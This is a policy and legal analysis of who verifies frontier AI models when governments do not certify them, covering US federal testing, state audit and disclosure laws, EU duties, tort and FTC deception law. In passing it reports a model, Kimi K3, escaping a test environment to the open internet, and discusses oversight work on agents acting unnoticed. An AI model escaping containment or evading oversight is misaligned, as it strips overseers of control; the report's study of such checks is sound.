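# Who Must Check Frontier AI Models When Governments Do Not Certify Them

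## What have governments declined to certify, and what do they still do?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Several US laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. A few companies, called developers, train these models, and many more organisations, called deployers, build them into their own products and work. The same model may draft contracts for a law firm and search a hospital's network for security holes, so its faults can affect people who have never dealt with its developer.

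The US and British governments employ people to test frontier models, and the European Union imposes legal duties on the companies that supply them. None of the three certifies that a frontier model is safe. Verification, which means using evidence to check whether claims about a model's safety or a developer's practices are true, is therefore left to other parties and may not happen at all.

### Four kinds of check and three burdens

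Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating evaluation, audit, certification and licensing as interchangeable. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might give the model 41 known software flaws and count how many it exploits. An audit is an outside examination of a developer's practices, records and claims against stated criteria, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised in its safety policy. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that something meets a standard. Licensing, also called preclearance, requires a company to get official permission before releasing a product.

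A government can do any one of these without the others. American car safety, a comparison the Associated Press drew in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), shows how they fit together. Federal researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards, and manufacturers then certify their own cars against those standards. Frontier AI has rough equivalents of the crash tests but lacks the standards. No government has published a test score at which a frontier model counts as safe, so an agency issuing certificates now would have very little to certify against.

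Checking also involves a duty, work and a cost, which can fall on different parties. The duty falls on whoever is responsible by law or contract if the check never happens. Whoever runs the tests and reads the records does the work, and the cost falls on whoever pays for fees and staff time or bears the losses when a fault goes unnoticed. With company accounts, the company has the duty, an accounting firm does the work and the shareholders end up paying. For frontier models in the United States, federal agencies do part of the work by agreement with the developers. The federal policy described below puts no duty to check on anyone, although some states have written audit or disclosure duties into law.

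### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The central federal document is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns the defence of government computer networks. Section 3 covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the Director of the National Security Agency, the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a testing scheme. The Commerce Department, which already had an AI testing unit, got only a consulting role.

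Section 3(a) of the order calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director determines which models are covered after consulting other officials, and the agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the threshold is based only on cyber capability, the order as written would not cover a model that gave dangerous help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

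The designation records that a model is powerful, not whether it is safe. If anything, the order treats covered models as tools that defenders should get early. Section 2(c) directs officials to help federal agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

Under Section 3(b), developers may choose to ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. They may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and work with officials to pick the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order places the 30 days before release "to other trusted partners", which could be some time before public release. Press accounts usually describe the period as running before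 public release instead. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

Section 3 attaches no consequence to the result. It sets no pass mark and includes no step at which an official approves the release. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This provision governs only how section 3 is interpreted and does not remove any power an agency holds under another law. Section 5(a) explicitly preserves existing legal authority, which mattered ten days later.

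The framework that section 3(b) called for exists, but the public has not seen it. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline but declined to say what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Outsiders had expected to read it because the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

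A day later, three sources confirmed that only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Staff-level talks that day, which included Nvidia staff, had touched on open-source models. Outsiders could not tell who the trusted partners were or whether they included any foreign government. An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies in the process. It adds that, judging by leaks, the framework seems not to address many of the core safety concerns, though this is hard to assess without the document. As of 10 September, the White House had still not released it, CBS News (2026) reported.

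So a bank or hospital that wants to rely on the federal scheme does not know what the tests measure, where the threshold lies, which models are above it or what the developer agreed to. The obvious reason to keep the benchmark secret is that attackers could learn from a published cyber test what the government worries about, and developers could train their models to pass it. That reason is much weaker for the framework, which is largely procedure.

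### From CAISI to CAISSI

The government's older testing effort is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's statement, Lutnick said that regulation had been disguised as national security and that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The testing continued, and in May 2026 the centre signed new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

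In April the administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. In the week after Trump signed the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect, though internal testing was to continue. Gizmodo, citing the same reporting, adds that some officials thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. In July Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

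The unit has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the unit's tasks, which changed less than its name. They include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, and help with voluntary standards. The list also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, but it does not include certifying models.

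In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader, that it "has stopped publishing its research", and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, were the source for the request. Critics cited in the ABC News version of the story fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others see a chance for the very small centre to gain prominence and funding.

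The statement about publishing is too broad, at least as a description of NIST's own website. On 17 July, five weeks after the reported halt, the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly downloadable weights. CAISI (2026) put its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older. On 23 July the centre and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's news list then shows an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide open for comments until February 2027.

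That list has no separate assessment of an American model after June 2026. This is probably what the Associated Press and members of Congress meant, and it suggests that the halt applied to domestic models, whether or not it was written that way. But the public may have lost less than the headlines implied, because the centre's public reports had also been about the Chinese company DeepSeek before the halt. One of them placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The only stand-alone test of an American model on the list dates from the Biden-era institute, which ran it jointly with the British. The centre does still use American models for comparison. Its full report on GLM-5.2 measures the Chinese model against the US frontier (CAISI, 2026), so readers can learn something about both.

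Even the centre's assessments of Chinese models have become narrower. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August about reports that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed it to study both. The key findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with those reports, since they cover capability, safeguards and security but not political content. Khanna (2026) also asked why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Those documents would have helped outsiders learn what the agreements let the testers see.

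### Testing in Britain, duties in Europe

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the nearest foreign equivalent, and it publishes more freely. Its online trends report gives results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two kinds of test. Narrow tasks measure single cyber skills at four levels of difficulty, while "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with weaknesses, measure whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. But UK AISI is a research body, and when the British government founded it in 2023, ministers made clear that it was not a regulator and that its tests were not meant to label any system safe. A developer does not need its approval to release a model in Britain.

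The EU, by contrast, has put legal duties first and government testing second. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some biometric products, to complete a conformity assessment. In certain cases, an approved outside organisation (a "notified body") examines the system and issues a certificate under Article 44. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which does not provide for certificates.

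Article 53 instead requires providers of such models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American figure. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (attempts to make them misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They can sign an approved code of practice as evidence that they comply, but signing does not mean that an authority has certified the model.

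Of the three burdens, the EU has placed the duty and most of the work on the provider. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and Article 93 allows it to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can use these powers after the fact or on suspicion. If a deployer builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk product, the product may need a certificate, which a careless reader could mistake for a certificate of the underlying model.

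### Stopping a release without certifying anything

On 12 June, ten days after the June order disclaimed any licensing scheme, the US Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence for two frontier models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that one named company needs a licence for a particular item, issued without a general rule. Anthropic had to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models to any foreign person anywhere. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

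American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The letter likewise covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Fortune (2026) reported that late that Friday the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including American customers, arguing that the scope of the instruction left it no choice. Presumably Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were citizens.

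The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic said the legal basis was "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Commerce later authorised release to certain trusted partners, and on 30 June it ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after losing it.

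By its text, section 3(c) did not rule out the directive, because it limits what section 3 can authorise and Commerce relied on export powers that section 5(a) left alone. In substance, the difference between the directive and the licensing that section 3(c) rules out is harder to see, since a company needed official permission to supply its product to a large part of its market. The directive ended quickly, which left open whether the export rules cover customers who use a model over the internet without receiving a copy.

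The episode shows that a government can decline to certify models and still control them. The US government kept the power to stop a release but took on none of the responsibilities of certifying a model, such as stating a standard, showing that the model met it, and answering for that statement if it proved wrong. Customers faced the interruption but received no official finding they could read.

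### What "tested by government" tells a buyer

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all had testing arrangements with the US centre, so the phrase could appear in many sales documents. An arrangement with the company does not show that testers examined the model on offer. If they did, a buyer can infer that government staff had access to some version of the model and ran some tests on it, most likely on cyberattack or on biological and chemical weapons. Such testing is useful because government testers sometimes work with a model's safeguards switched off, which few customers will get to do, and because a developer who lets them in before release has a chance to fix what they find.

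A buyer cannot conclude that the model passed, because the federal scheme sets no standard for passing. Its only threshold, which is secret, identifies models capable enough to matter. A buyer also cannot assume that a bad result would have been made public, because the centre has published no separate assessment of an American model since June.

The joint study of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI shows how many limitations a claim of government testing can leave out, even when the testers publish everything. The two institutes called their results preliminary and drew them from a small set of benchmarks. Their figure for Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit on that benchmark, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on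 average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in. The American models in the comparison ran with their safeguards disabled, so their scores don't describe the products customers would buy.

Those disclosures are good, but they leave out most of what a deployer needs to know. The July study covered hacking skill, but not whether the model gives accurate answers, leaks customer data or stays within its instructions. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August during a third party's performance testing and reached the open internet. The study had shown that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but not that it might leave the sandbox.

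A model's continued sale is only weak evidence that the government approves of it. Some buyers may reason that a government able to pull Fable 5 within hours would have pulled any other model that worried it. But Fable 5 was itself on sale until the evening the directive arrived, so its availability that morning was no sign of approval. Buyers would do better to ask the developer which version the testers had, which safeguards were on, what the testers measured and whether buyers may read the results. How much the developer can answer may depend on nondisclosure terms in a framework that only the participating companies have seen.

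## What checking does the law still require, and of whom?

Statutes in California, New York and Illinois specify in advance what developers of frontier models must assess and publish. Only the Illinois statute requires an outsider to confirm what the developer has written, starting in 2028. American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, does not specify checks in advance, but it can make a company pay for harm that a reasonable check would have prevented.

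### What California and New York make developers publish

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model above the usual threshold of 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

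The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a model that gives thousands of patients slightly wrong doses, one at a time.

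When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

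New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of these duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. It also creates a rule-making office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York could require more disclosure without a new statute, though the office probably could not require audits.

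Neither state requires an outsider to confirm any of this. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but a developer that uses none can comply by saying so.

Legislators in both states considered requiring outside checks but dropped the idea. California's removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September. The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's first version also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*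 adds that the final act also lost the bill's whistleblower protections.

Losing those protections also weakens verification, because employees are among the few people who can tell whether a published framework matches what the company does. California kept them in SB 53, which protects staff responsible for handling safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law.

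*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, makes a principled case for starting with disclosure: early rules for a fast-changing technology may lock in bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed. On this account, SB 53 trusts developers to design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, and government bodies then verify the claims. But the statute's provisions for verification are much less developed. Officials can review incident reports and quarterly summaries, and sue over false statements. SB 53 itself gives them no right to inspect a company's records or test a model, so much of their work would be comparing one company document with another. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

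Which developers the law covers depends partly on their own figures. CSIS notes that public estimates by the research group Epoch AI in May 2026 put only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google are missing, probably because developers rarely publish their training totals and the estimates lag as a result. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to consider definitions that people other than the developer can verify. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the companies that have registered as large frontier developers, which will at least show which companies think the law applies to them.

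### The Illinois audit

Illinois legislators kept a third-party audit requirement of the kind that California and New York removed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill before it passed. Both companies are likely to be audited under the law, and evidently they either found the audits acceptable or preferred a burden that their rivals would share.

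The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. The first auditors may therefore examine frameworks that Illinois has only just begun to require, although California already requires the same companies to have one.

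The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but no payment may depend on the results. The developer chooses the auditor, and no state body licenses or approves auditors. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, since accountants may lack the technical knowledge and safety researchers may lack audit experience.

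The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies publish detailed rules on what counts as enough evidence. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent, so the first auditors will have to decide much of this themselves. They are entitled to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not explicitly give them access to the model, and they could perhaps finish an audit without testing it.

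The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. The auditor lists the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor then signs to certify the results of the audit, but the signature does not give buyers a certificate for the model.

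The auditor examines compliance only with "this Section", meaning section 10, which contains the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries of risk from internal use. Several law firms instead describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act. The duty to report safety incidents is in section 15 and the whistleblower rules are in section 20, so the mandatory audit covers neither. A developer could hide an incident from the state and still receive a clean audit report, unless the concealment also broke its framework or made one of its public statements false.

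The audit could cover a lot within section 10, because the section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A thorough auditor would have to compare the company's public statements with its records. But the auditor has no duty to judge whether the framework is adequate. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run one round of biological-weapons testing before each release, and outside experts consider three rounds the minimum. If the developer runs that one round, it has complied on that point, and the auditor does not have to report that one was too few.

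A developer that skips the audit, publishes a false statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller. Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty section applies to developers and sets no penalty for careless auditing.

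The Act also lets a developer comply by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that law or document also requires independent audits. Executive Order 14409 requires none, so it would not qualify. The federal government might also try to remove the state laws. President Trump had ordered a task force to challenge burdensome ones in court, but AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June that the White House had given no sign of having challenged any.

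### Does Illinois see the whole report?

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. Law firms differ on what the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision explicitly entitling any state body to the unredacted text. Cooley tells clients that the developer must publish a redacted version and "provide the audit report" to the two offices, which seems to mean the full report.

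The statute's wording supports DLA Piper's reading. Section 10(d)(4)(A) requires the developer to send both offices a copy of "the redacted report", and paragraph (B) gives them access on request, but "with redactions". The doubt probably comes from section 15(f)(3), which exempts any unredacted version in either office's possession from freedom-of-information requests but does not require anyone to hand one over. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so it might volunteer a copy, and the attorney general could presumably demand one as evidence in a lawsuit.

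The developer makes the first decision about what the state can read. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. No outsider except the auditor, who may have a duty of confidentiality, will normally be able to tell whether a redaction was necessary.

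### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires providers to evaluate the model itself but lets them do so in-house. According to CSIS, providers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also commit to having third parties evaluate their models. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to an existing one that counts as safe enough, or if they cannot find adequate experts.

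Even in this form, the commitment was controversial. Industry objected that it went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The commitment's effect will depend on its exceptions. Developers often release models that closely resemble their predecessors, and qualified evaluators are scarce, so a provider that reads both exceptions broadly could go a long time without an outside evaluation.

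An evaluator under the European code tests what a model can do and need not check whether the company kept its other promises. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, but need not test the model. From 2028, a developer that has signed the code and also falls under SB 315 would have outsiders checking both, though perhaps never the same ones, and no one would have to combine their findings.

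### When skipping a check is careless

Someone harmed by a frontier model cannot sue under these state laws. New York and Illinois expressly create no private right of action, and California leaves its penalties to the attorney general to enforce. But all three laws preserve duties under other law, most importantly negligence. A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

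The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and it sank with a cargo of government flour. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L.

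This version assumes that the precaution removes the risk. A check usually only lowers the probability, say from P₀ to P₁, so the test becomes:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Suppose a check costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. The expected loss would fall from $10 million to $5 million. Because that $5 million reduction exceeds the check's cost, a developer that skips the check looks careless.

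The formula also indicates when a developer can stop checking. If a second $2 million check would halve the remaining risk to 0.25%, it would save $2.5 million in expected losses and is still worth running. A third that halved the risk again would save only $1.25 million, so a developer could reasonably skip it. Similarly, a customer who repeats a test that the developer has already run well bears the full cost of the test but has very little effect on P, unless the repeat covers something the developer missed.

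The outcome of a real case would depend on what counts toward each term. The burden includes delay, which may cost a developer more than the testers do. A company at the $500 million threshold takes in about $9.6 million a week. If a week's delay permanently lost the company a third of that, the check would cost $5.2 million in all, and the company would be excused for skipping it under the formula. L includes everyone's losses, not just the developer's, so a company that counts only the harm to its own business will check too little. A check lowers P only if somebody acts on the result, so a developer that spends $2 million on a test, finds a fault and releases the model unchanged has not reduced the risk.

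Nobody can estimate the probability of harm from a frontier model to within half a percentage point. Hand admitted in 1949 that the cost of care was the only one of his formula's three quantities that could ever be estimated numerically, and often even that could not. Courts mostly ask juries a looser question about what a reasonable person would have done. The formula is still useful because it shows that the two sides would be arguing about how much the check cost, how much it would have found, and how bad the loss could have been.

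### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply?

Courts apply the Hand formula to one defendant at a time, so it does not settle which of several companies should have run the check. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who later became a federal judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Because that party knows it will bear the loss, it has a reason to compare the costs of prevention and accidents itself, and a court does not have to.

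For faults in the model itself, this party is usually the developer. Whether a model will help design a pathogen or break out of a test environment depends on its training and safeguards, which customers did not build and mostly cannot inspect. One good test also serves every customer. If testing for a fault would cost the developer $2 million and each of 1,000 deployers $50,000, leaving the testing to the deployers would cost $50 million in total and probably produce worse tests.

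When the danger comes from the setting in which a model is used, the deployer is the cheaper avoider, provided that the developer has told it how the model tends to fail. A hospital that lets a model alter prescriptions knows which records the model can reach, which staff review its output and what a mistake would do, but the developer does not. Requiring a pharmacist's approval for each change may cost the hospital little, while the developer could achieve the same result only by restricting the model for everyone. If the developer doesn't disclose a weakness, the deployer can't guard against it cheaply, and the responsibility can move back to the developer.

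The theory fits users less well. A lawyer who asks a model for precedents can easily look them up before filing. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital could avoid the harm by not attacking, so on a literal reading the criminal is the cheapest avoider. But the threat of damages does little to deter someone who cannot be identified or could not pay. Under Calabresi's reasoning, liability should then fall on the next party able to act, normally the developer or the deployer. Patients and bystanders who never chose to use the model can do almost nothing to prevent the harm.

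The state statutes fit this analysis for faults in the model, since they put the duties on developers, but they leave the setting in which the model is used to other law. Companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Unless another statute covers its industry, a deployer's duty to check comes mainly from negligence law and its contracts. Those contracts may also leave it with losses that the developer could have prevented more cheaply.

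### Do voluntary standards already bind?

One argument against new audit laws is that tort law already gives voluntary standards legal force. If developers publish safety frameworks and most of them test for dangerous capabilities, a court can treat those practices as evidence of reasonable care, and a company that falls short may have to pay damages.

Courts admit industry custom and a company's own policies as evidence, although neither is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court found two tugs unseaworthy for lacking working radios, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time. Following industry custom is therefore no excuse when the custom itself is inadequate. The Illinois audit will add to the evidence, since Cooley warns developers that audit findings may appear in litigation. A report describing a weakness that the company then ignored would be very useful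 to a claimant.

Proving causation is harder. In most civil cases the claimant must show that the check would, more likely than not, have prevented the harm. In the earlier example, the check cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%, so it would have prevented half of the disasters that happen without it, which is just short of that standard. If the claimant has only these statistics, the developer owes nothing, even though it was careless by Hand's formula. If the check had cut the risk to 0.4%, it would have prevented 60% of the disasters, and the developer could owe the whole $1 billion.

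Such a claim can still succeed with better evidence, such as logs showing that the fault was of exactly the kind the test would have caught. Some American courts, mainly in medical cases, also compensate people for a lost chance of a better outcome. But the developer holds most of the logs, and checks on a technology this new usually have modest success rates. So for many worthwhile checks, the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer less reason to run them than the Hand formula implies.

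Misuse by third parties makes it harder still to hold a developer liable. If a criminal uses a model to cause harm, the developer will argue that the crime caused the loss, not its own carelessness. New York's act expressly leaves large developers free to argue that someone else was responsible. The argument is weaker if the crime was the danger that called for precautions, and a developer whose framework has a chapter on cyberattacks will find it awkward to claim that nobody could have foreseen one. Even so, courts are often reluctant to impose a duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes. A developer can also argue that the attacker would have used a different model. That becomes more plausible as openly downloadable models such as GLM-5.2 match what the leading American models could do several months earlier.

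Courts have little precedent for the largest losses. A judge deciding whether a driver took reasonable care can draw on a century of collisions, but there is no comparable record for engineered pandemics or for AI agents that disable a payment network. The law may also exclude much of the damage, because many American courts refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases when the claimant has suffered no injury or property damage. A long network outage would cause mostly such losses. Even where the law allows compensation, a big enough disaster would cost more than the developer could pay.

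Tort law therefore gives voluntary standards the most force when someone suffers an ordinary injury, the logs survive and the fault is easy to identify. It is least useful for the catastrophes that the state statutes define. Because it applies after harm has occurred, it can encourage a developer to check a model, but it doesn't give anyone else a way to find out beforehand whether the developer did.

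### Safety claims under deception law

Deception law avoids several of these difficulties because it does not depend on an injury. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove intent to mislead. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. A developer that advertises that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities therefore needs to have run the tests.

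In 2026 the FTC investigated the safety records of two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported the investigation on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public. In mid-October, Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. It sought internal records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026), which relays Axios. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its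 share offering to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

A subpoena lets the agency compare a company's public claims with its private records, though it is not a finding that the company deceived anyone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not give the state offices that receive developers' reports a way to make that comparison, which can be broad. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*, the FTC earlier demanded OpenAI's public statements about the accuracy of its products, its disclosures about their limits and risks, and descriptions of how it had marketed them to business customers.

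On its own, deception law gives developers a reason to say nothing about safety, since a developer that makes no safety promises has said nothing false. The state statutes make this harder by requiring the largest developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries, which the FTC can then test like other public claims. All three state laws excuse a false statement that the developer made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. The federal rule in section 5 is stricter on this point, because good faith alone is not a defence.

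The FTC would still have to show that a safety claim mattered to customers. The agency presumes that express claims are material, but a developer could reply that few people choose a chatbot because of a paragraph about pathogen tests in a long technical document. The agency would have a stronger case if the developer said in its marketing that the model cannot leak a hospital's data.

If the FTC proved deception, the remedy could include outside checks. In 2011 Google settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises when it launched Buzz, a social network. The settlement required regular independent privacy audits for 20 years. A similar order against a frontier developer could require outside audits of its safety claims, and it would apply in every state without a new audit law from Congress.

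## Who audits frontier developers today, and what can they see?

If a state law or an FTC order requires an outside audit, the developer has to find someone able to do it. Several kinds of organisation already check parts of what frontier developers do, usually because a developer invited them. Only the nonprofit METR appears to have published assessments that draw on a broad range of a developer's internal records. The developer removed most of the best evidence from the most detailed of these assessments before publication.

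### The organisations that do the checking

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It used to concentrate on what agents could do on a computer, but now also examines whether they might take actions nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice and stop them. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and publishes its findings.

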